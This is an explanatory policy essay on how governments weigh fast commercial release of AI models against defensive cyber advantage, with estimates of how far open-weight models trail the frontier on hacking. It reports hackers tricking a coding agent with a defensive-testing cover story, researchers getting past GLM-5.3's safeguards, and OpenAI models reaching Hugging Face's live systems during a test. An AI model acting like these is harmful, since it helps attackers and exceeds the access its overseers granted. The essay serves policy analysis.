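# How states weigh commercial speed against defensive advantage in AI competition

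## The competing states and the choice they face

States, mainly the United States and China, are competing over whose firms build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and who gets to use them. Governments want their country's firms to sell AI early and widely, but they also want their hospitals, banks, ministries and power grids to be hard to attack by the time rivals and criminals have equally capable AI. These goals conflict when a firm finishes a model that customers would pay a great deal for and that is also very good at finding ways into other people's computers. Most AI products, such as better translation tools, do not create this conflict because nobody needs to hold them back.

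### Who builds the models, and how governments act on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it can fall well behind within a year. Private firms build nearly all of these models, and nearly all of those firms are American or Chinese. Good counts exist for a wider class, "notable" models, which researchers pick by hand for their technical advance, historical importance or citations. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, lists 95 of them for 2025. Companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, France and Canada had one each. A later web edition from Stanford HAI gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, probably because the underlying database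 keeps growing.

Compute and money explain much of this. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models, and very few organisations can afford enough of it. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows that the share of AI supercomputers held by governments and universities has shrunk. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web (2026), though that comparison leaves out state money, which matters more in China.

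Firms let customers reach a model in two main ways. With a closed model, the customer sends requests to the firm's servers, and the firm can watch the traffic or close the account. With an open-weight model, the firm publishes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough compute can then download and run the model, and nobody can withdraw access afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now lead them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the full weights within two weeks.

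A government that builds no frontier model of its own has to work through the firms that do. It can be their customer, as in June 2026, when President Trump told national-security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It can also subsidise firms or buy stakes in them. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* page lists a deal for a 10% public stake in the chipmaker Intel among the president's achievements.

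Export controls require a government licence before a good, a technology or a model may go to foreigners. A recent American control, in force since 19 November 2026, covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Analysts in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect it to most affect pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities and uses most compute. China has export controls too, and Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing could one day restrict its own firms' models.

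Testing is the newest of these tools. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release, and rules out a compulsory licence (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It is hard to judge from outside how voluntary this is in practice. Officials finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Conner calls the result de facto licensing (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A firm that sells to the military and needs export licences has good reason to agree when officials ask. Some commitments are more specific. On 3 December 2026, six American companies undertook, under a voluntary accord, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of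 AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The legal meaning is the same for now, and the order does not bind private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that outdoes people at every task, and Tom's Hardware warned of the confusion in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The "SI Action Plan" on the White House page is the renamed 2025 AI Action Plan, and a "Chinese SI model" in an American headline means a Chinese AI model.

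### Software flaws, and why one model serves attackers and defenders

Companies pay for AI models that write good code, but the same skill makes these models a security problem, because people find software vulnerabilities by reading code closely. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read passwords from the computer's memory.

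Someone looking for a software flaw typically reads the code and guesses where the programmer forgot a check. For example, a form might accept more text than the program has room for. The searcher tests the guess by running the program with an input that should trigger the mistake. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point. The attacker then turns the input into an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get in, while the defender writes a patch that corrects the mistake. The defender has to get the patch onto every affected machine, because the attacker needs only one that still has the flaw.

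Woodward and Rogoyski collect cases of AI being used for both attack and defence. In September 2025 the American firm Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, though only a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Two months earlier, Google's Big Sleep agent had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers knew about, and the flaw was patched before they could exploit it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest in which systems found, exploited and patched flaws in real open-source projects without human help.

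The hackers' cover story shows why a firm cannot simply train out a model's dangerous abilities. A model that refused every request to look for software flaws would be useless to the people who maintain the software, and a maintainer's request can look exactly like a thief's.

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-run campaigns have so far got in through familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet create access where security is sound. That may change, because they also recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw during a test with reduced safeguards and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

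### The two aims

Commercial speed is how fast a country's firms develop, release and sell AI, at home and abroad. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House says the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Sales help to pay for the next round of chips and training, and foreign businesses that have built products on a model find it awkward to switch. "Whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world", said an OpenAI executive quoted in Axios's *AI's global race in the dark*, though the article itself argues that the race has no clear prize or finish line. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), China's government cares less about owning the single best model than about diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across an economy, and about exporting cheap models that are good enough. Under either approach, firms must release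 their products to earn revenue or spread their use.

Defensive advantage is the protection a country gains when its defenders use a capability, or prepare for it, before attackers have it. In practice, defenders repair flaws, replace old systems and train staff. A country can gain this advantage without selling anything. The advantage at least partly disappears once others catch up, and JPMorganChase assumes that China will develop technology comparable to Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that success depends on defenders adopting AI at least as quickly as attackers do. Who has the model first matters a great deal for defensive advantage.

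### One day's decision

In 2026, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Suppose a firm tests a similar model, and it finds dozens of serious, unpatched flaws in a browser and an operating system that hundreds of millions of people use. The firm wants to launch the model, and it tells its government. Officials do not know whether a rival is weeks or a year behind, or whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about some of the same flaws.

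States can let the firm sell the model. The firm then earns money from the first day, and customers abroad start to build on the model. Every company with a security team can use it to check its own code, including thousands of small software makers that no official would have thought to put on a list. But attackers can buy it too, and they start with flaws that have not yet been fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier systems already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If the model runs on the firm's own servers, its staff can look for misuse and cut off those responsible, but if the firm publishes the weights, it cannot take them back from anyone who has a copy.

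States can also ask developers to delay a release. A few weeks give engineers time to strengthen the safeguards and software makers time to repair flaws, provided that somebody tells them what the flaws are. Firms sometimes choose to wait. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive said the delay could be extended if progress by January did not satisfy the company. The risk is that a competitor launches in the meantime, in which case the firm loses sales and the country gains only as much safety as its defenders managed to build in those weeks. A delay also keeps the model from honest customers who would have used it to check their own systems.

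The third possibility is staged access, in which a firm gives the model first to vetted defenders or government testers and only later to everyone. The makers of the browser and the operating system, along with some banks and power companies, use the model to find flaws and repair them before the general launch. But somebody has to choose who gets early access, and the organisations left out, such as a rural hospital with old computers and no security staff, may be the easiest to attack. A longer list protects more of the country but gives thieves more places to steal access from. Early access also gives a bank an advantage over its competitors, and the AI firm can sell only to customers whom officials approve. The Trump administration tried a version of this in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to admit customers one approval at a time, as Stan (2026)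 reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

Finally, they can forbid the model's export. Foreign hackers and rival governments then lose lawful access, as do foreign developers who might have used it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability. Defenders at home keep the model, and the firm keeps its domestic market. But criminals at home keep the model too, and a determined foreigner may get in through someone else's account. Much of the harm falls on allies, whose hospitals run the same browser and who can no longer use the model to check software that only they have. Foreign businesses that lose a product overnight may build on another country's next time. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a firm cannot easily tell which users are foreign. When the US government demanded export licences for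 two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone.

Officials can combine these measures, for example by restricting a model for a month, then allowing sales at home, and licensing exports last. They can widen access at any time, but they cannot take back weights that people have downloaded or an exploit that an attacker has built. Waiting can also do lasting harm, because the firm may never win back customers who went elsewhere in the meantime. All four options apply only to a model that a home firm controls. If a firm in the other country publishes an open-weight model with the same ability the next day, the officials' choice will have much less effect.

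## What a lead in AI is and how long it lasts

A government that holds back a model gains only as much time as its lead lasts. But people who say a country "leads in AI" can mean different things, some of which have little to do with time.

### Four ways to lead

A country can lead in AI because one of its firms was the first to build a model with a particular ability, or because its best model is far ahead of the next country's. It can also lead because more people and businesses rely on its AI than on any other country's, or because its computers are harder to break into than other countries'.

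The first firm to reach a capability may be only a week ahead of the next. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. None of these American firms had much of a lead over the others, though the United States as a whole could still have one over China.

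Who leads in AI use depends on how use is measured. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten busiest in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. A country can also lead in use without building frontier models. Alina Polyakova of the think tank CEPA calls Ukraine the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI. She thinks who is winning depends on what you measure, with the United States ahead on capability and capital, and China on cost and industrial capacity.

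A state could have a firm with the world's best model by a wide margin, while few of its businesses use the model and its hospitals run old, unpatched software. That state would be behind on use, and it might be worse protected than countries with no AI industry. The model won't protect the hospitals until someone runs it on their software and installs the fixes.

An attacker does not need the best model. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have far more time to exploit a flaw when a hospital installs updates months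 late. A critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that hospitals, unlike ransomware crews, cannot change tactics in a week.

The state in this example leads in building AI but is badly defended. Its large lead gives it time to prepare, a period that AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". The state is protected only if it uses that time.

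### Ahead of whom?

A capability lead is the time between one party's first model with a given capability and another party's first model with it. A government may have a lead over a rival state or over the general public. America's lead over China lasts until China has a comparable model, even one that never leaves a company's servers or a ministry. America's lead over the general public lasts until someone, in any country, publishes comparable weights.

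The lead over a rival matters for espionage and war, and the lead over models that anyone can download determines when criminals can run the capability on their own machines, where no company can see them. Criminals can use the capability earlier by deceiving a closed model, as hackers did with Anthropic's coding agent, but the company may notice them.

Delaying the release of a model's weights can give defenders a short lead over criminals. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks China had the model and a few chosen security partners could test it, but criminals could not download it. Z.ai then published the weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone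 use and change them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. In July, Moonshot had planned a gap of only eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights.

Among models with public scores, there is little sign that China's closed models are better than its open ones. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with overlapping margins of error. The lag of open-weight models is therefore also a fair estimate of China's lag in the spring of 2026. That would change if Beijing told its firms to keep their weights private, and outsiders already cannot score a model that a Chinese company or the Chinese state keeps to itself.

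American firms can also shorten the public's lag behind the frontier by publishing model weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. If an American firm published the weights of a model near the frontier, criminals would have it immediately, however far behind China was.

### Turning scores into months

The most widely quoted estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's researchers took the best open-weight model then available. They found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one, and counted the days since.

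"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

If the best score in the world rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, a model 5 points behind is 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4 months behind. If progress at the frontier slowed to 10 points a year, the same 5 points would equal 6 months. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, that is a little over six months, close to the stricter count. Six months therefore seems the better estimate of when an open model equals an earlier closed one. Four months is roughly when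 one can no longer rule that out, so it is the safer assumption for a hospital deciding how fast to patch.

Other general estimates are of the same order. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign in its index that the lag is shrinking. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which count the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

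All these estimates measure how long ago the closed frontier was where open models are now, which may differ from how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with figures from another index. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and it was not yet known how long open models would take to gain those nine points.

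### How far behind on hacking

General test scores are a poor measure of hacking ability, so governments have tested for it directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

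The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall there when it loses track of a long plan rather than because it cannot hack.

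AISI warns against generalising from these results. Open models had caught up with the closed models of February, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule. The results also don't show how far behind open models are in other abilities, and the gap can differ from one ability to another. The American government's testing body, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), found that GLM-5.2 resembled a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model on hacking, which put it about six months behind in general and about four months behind on hacking.

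UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives scores but no lag in months. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

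On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times in ten. Even one success in ten matters, because a criminal with the weights can try again after each failure. However, the network was an easy target because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had built in for the attacker.

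The institutes call the assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from a closed model than its score suggests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in what criminals can use is therefore smaller than the gap in the scores.

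GLM-5.3 arrived three weeks later. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had scored above 80%, so on this test an open model took about four months to match the model that had alarmed governments in April. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, so its claims should not be treated as conclusive.

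An independent estimate of the lag is a little longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) find that the open model GLM-5.3 matches where closed models were six to seven months earlier on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Before the April jumps, Lyptus Research had already found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of task a model can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

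### What shortens a lead

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the cause of shrinking leads that American firms complain about most. It is usually much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. It requires access to the stronger model, so copying can begin as soon as a firm starts selling that model. If the firm first gives access only to a short list of vetted defenders, copiers have to wait for the wider release unless one of them gets onto the list.

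Outsiders find it hard to prove that a particular model is a copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not respond. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, by the blogger thezvi, treats copying from Claude as established fact. That copying may well have happened, but any copying from the public version of GPT-5.5 had to be quick, because OpenAI released it less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

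Theft would end a lead even faster. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the model that day, so the developer loses its lead over the thief. Everyone else still has to wait unless the thief publishes the weights.

Followers can also train models with less computation than leaders did. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-5, came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Sometimes a firm can improve a model without training a new base. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer sharpens particular skills. That stage included practice on hacking tasks.

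A follower with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Polyakova thinks American chip controls may be slowing China but are clearly not stopping it.

### How far to trust the numbers

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks that makers of open models may do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. This correction could be too large, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models, and a poorly configured host lowers the score.

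Firms also keep some of their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and an index cannot include a model that nobody outside has scored. The lead starts when the firm has the model, so the first public sign of the capability can come when the lead is half over. Published lags may therefore understate the time available to defenders with early access and overstate it for those without.

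Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. That is no obstacle to a foreign intelligence service, but a criminal gang would have to rent the machines, use a smaller model or wait. The wait may be short, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Renting is also affordable. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

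More spending also gets more out of the same model. In the Lyptus tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert about three hours when it had a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take ten and a half hours. A lag measured on a small budget may therefore offer little protection against an attacker with a large one.

None of these measurements supports an official's claim that America's lead is down to "weeks". The shortest, Raschka's 93 days, is more than thirteen weeks. "Weeks" does describe the interval between the launch of a Chinese model and the release of its weights, which may be the source of the impression. Anthropic overestimated how long its lead would last, if its later account of GLM-5.3 is right. Gorsky reports that the company expected others to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, but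 by Anthropic's own reckoning it took five.

Software makers can fix a great many flaws in five months. Gorsky is concerned about countries that lack trained staff, computing power and money, which need years to build the capacity to respond to a threat that advances in months. The hospitals in the earlier example are in much the same position if they have to replace their old systems rather than patch them.

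## The case for leading through commercial speed

A lead of four to six months gives a country little time to secure its hospitals and power grids, but it is long enough for a firm to win many customers. People who want governments to favour commercial speed argue that national power rests mainly on economic strength. AI sales pay for the chips that train the next model, and countries that build on American chips and models come to depend on them and adopt American standards. If a government makes its firms wait, those countries buy from China instead. They conclude that a government should remove whatever slows its AI firms down and help them export.

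### Market share as the measure of winning

David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of this argument. In June 2025 he told a Washington conference that he would count it as a win if American technology made up "80 percent of global compute" in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks lays out how US can win AI race, warns of repercussions*. To get there, he said, American companies had to out-innovate their rivals, build the most computing power and sign up the most partners abroad. He complained that officials in Washington instinctively restrict technology, while Silicon Valley companies want people to adopt it. He still accepted some limits, such as keeping advanced chips from America's adversaries.

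Sacks uses the 80% figure loosely. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* quotes him saying in Pittsburgh that if China's Huawei had 80% of the market, "we did something very, very wrong". His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan also says "the metric is market share", meaning the use of American chips, models and applications together. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that such a share is hard to calculate.

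Which country is leading depends on the measure. America is already near Sacks's target if one counts compute, and in mid-2025 closed models, most of them American, earned nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter. But Chinese models now process more than half of the tokens there, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover* (2026) by Wing, a venture-capital firm. OpenRouter's data exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Google, so China's share of all use is probably much smaller.

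The administration turned the argument into policy with its AI Action Plan of July 2025. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the White House wrote in the introduction. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award federal AI funding. It also calls for exporting the whole AI "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance. Failing to meet these countries' demand, according to the plan, would be "an unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. The plan includes security provisions but presents regulation mainly as an obstacle. Sacks was still making that case in January 2026. If the states had 1,200 different AI laws, he said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race",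 as Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports.

Many people who make this argument stand to profit from it. The plan's launch was a live podcast co-hosted by *All-In*, the investors' show that Sacks co-presents, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from companies such as the chip designer Arm, which welcomed the plans to promote exports of the American stack. Technology executives had earlier attacked a Biden-era rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips, and the Trump administration rescinded it. Axios observed that talk of beating China comes largely from the industry itself. An interested party can still be right, and companies that want tighter rules have interests too. Anthropic, for example, argued for controls on chip sales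 to China, where its competitor DeepSeek would be among the buyers.

### Economic strength as the source of power

Countries that adopt new technologies widely tend to grow faster, and over decades that growth can pay for a stronger military and increase their influence abroad. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, treats long-term productivity growth as the basis of great-power status.

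It is less clear that AI will raise productivity much, or soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* shows that estimates vary widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the gain in American total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8% a year to labour productivity for a decade, which compounds to almost 20%. Total factor productivity counts capital as well as labour, but that does not come close to explaining the gap. Acemoglu's estimate predates the best current models, and Anthropic sells the models it was assessing. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that productivity had started to rise years earlier for other reasons and that the effects of generative AI had barely begun to show.

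Supporters can reply that new technologies show up late in the statistics. The economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures, and the productivity boom came in the following decade. That is a fair defence of the premise, but it makes the date of any one launch less important, because if the economic gains take ten years to arrive, a six-week delay will hardly change them.

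### Paying for the next model

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Asia Times put the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $650 billion, while Alibaba, China's most ambitious investor, had committed about $53 billion over three years. That is about 37 times as much per year, but this compares four companies with one and excludes Chinese government spending. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that China's government spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over the past decade.

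Most of the American money comes from older businesses rather than from selling access to the latest model. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Amazon has its shops and cloud business. A later launch would barely affect what these companies can spend on data centres. The premise that early launches fund investment is more convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to fall back on and must persuade investors that customers will pay. Customers do pay more for the best models. Wing finds that Anthropic and Google still earn much more per token than Chinese developers, even though the Chinese models handle more traffic. If a cheaper model catches up within months, a firm can charge the highest price only for those months, so each week of delay costs it a lot of money.

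Extra spending may produce a smaller lead than these sums suggest, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, probably with far less computation. American companies may need their enormous budgets just to stay ahead, but losing a little revenue would not let China catch up.

### Dependence and standards

Foreign customers who have bought chips or moved their records to a company's cloud are easier to keep than those who have only bought access to a model. A ministry that has filled a data centre with Nvidia's chips has also paid for software that runs on them, and it cannot replace either quickly. By contrast, a developer who uses models through OpenRouter can switch models in an afternoon.

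The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter is evidence against the premise that an early lead keeps customers, though it is usually cited as a reason to hurry. Chinese models went from almost nothing to a majority there in eighteen months. Unless nearly all of the growth came from new customers, American models must have lost existing ones. A growing number of American companies also rely on Chinese open-weight models, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, even though they have American suppliers close at hand.

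The administration has also promised not to lock foreign buyers into American technology. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the president's science adviser said that America was not "imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in". Yet the Action Plan lists standards among the things America should export. If India can switch suppliers whenever it likes, American firms still earn money there, but Washington gains less influence over what India does.

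Supporters of the premise can answer that wide use brings advantages even when customers are free to switch suppliers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese industry put AI cheaply into factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data. That seems an advantage for China at home, but it is weaker abroad, because a factory in Brazil that runs downloaded weights on its own machines need not send any data back. Beijing also cannot cut off the factory's access to the model. A country that publishes its models therefore gives up much of the leverage that Sacks wants America to gain by selling its own.

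### Whether waiting hands markets to China

Chinese models have been gaining users while trailing the best American models. Shaping Tomorrow's *Beneath the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier but found it more cost-efficient than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. A month earlier, the State Department had told every embassy to warn about Chinese companies distilling American models, while conceding that those companies' models were among the most used on open-source platforms. Customers who choose a model eight months behind the best one care about price or about running it themselves, so launching the next American frontier model a few weeks sooner gives them no reason to switch.

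Customers who do want the best model can usually find another American one. In August 2025 Sacks himself celebrated that five major American companies were competing at the frontier and none dominated (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). If one waits six weeks, the other four are the first to gain. That hurts the firm that waits and may discourage firms from volunteering, but the country's market share need not fall.

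The outcome would be different if the government held back every American firm for long enough. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best that American laboratories have built. If all American models reached customers six weeks late, the American product on sale would still be about four and a half months ahead, but with an eight-month delay the Chinese product would be better as well as cheaper. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American releases, although a delay would also slow anyone who distills them. The premise is therefore sound as a warning against long, general restrictions, but much weaker as an argument against a short delay for one model.

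### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which examines how technology turns into national power, supports part of the commercial argument and undermines another part. Ding thinks a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than others do, whoever invented it. Such technologies, like steam power and electricity, keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work well in combination with other inventions. The usual view, which Ding calls the "leading sector" theory, is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry and keeping the profits.

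Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions, in an analysis that *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises. Britain led the first because it had large numbers of mechanics and engineers, many of them taught at night lectures in mechanics' institutes, who could install and adapt machines in many trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States overtook everyone by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and looked likely to overtake the United States, but American businesses of all kinds took up computers faster and Japan's challenge faded.

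Ding explains these outcomes by what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. He also runs a statistical test of the link between software-engineering skills and the spread of computers across a wider range of countries. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. By Ding's reasoning this is not alarming, because it matters more how many ordinary firms can find someone to make the software work. He judged the United States better placed than China in that respect.

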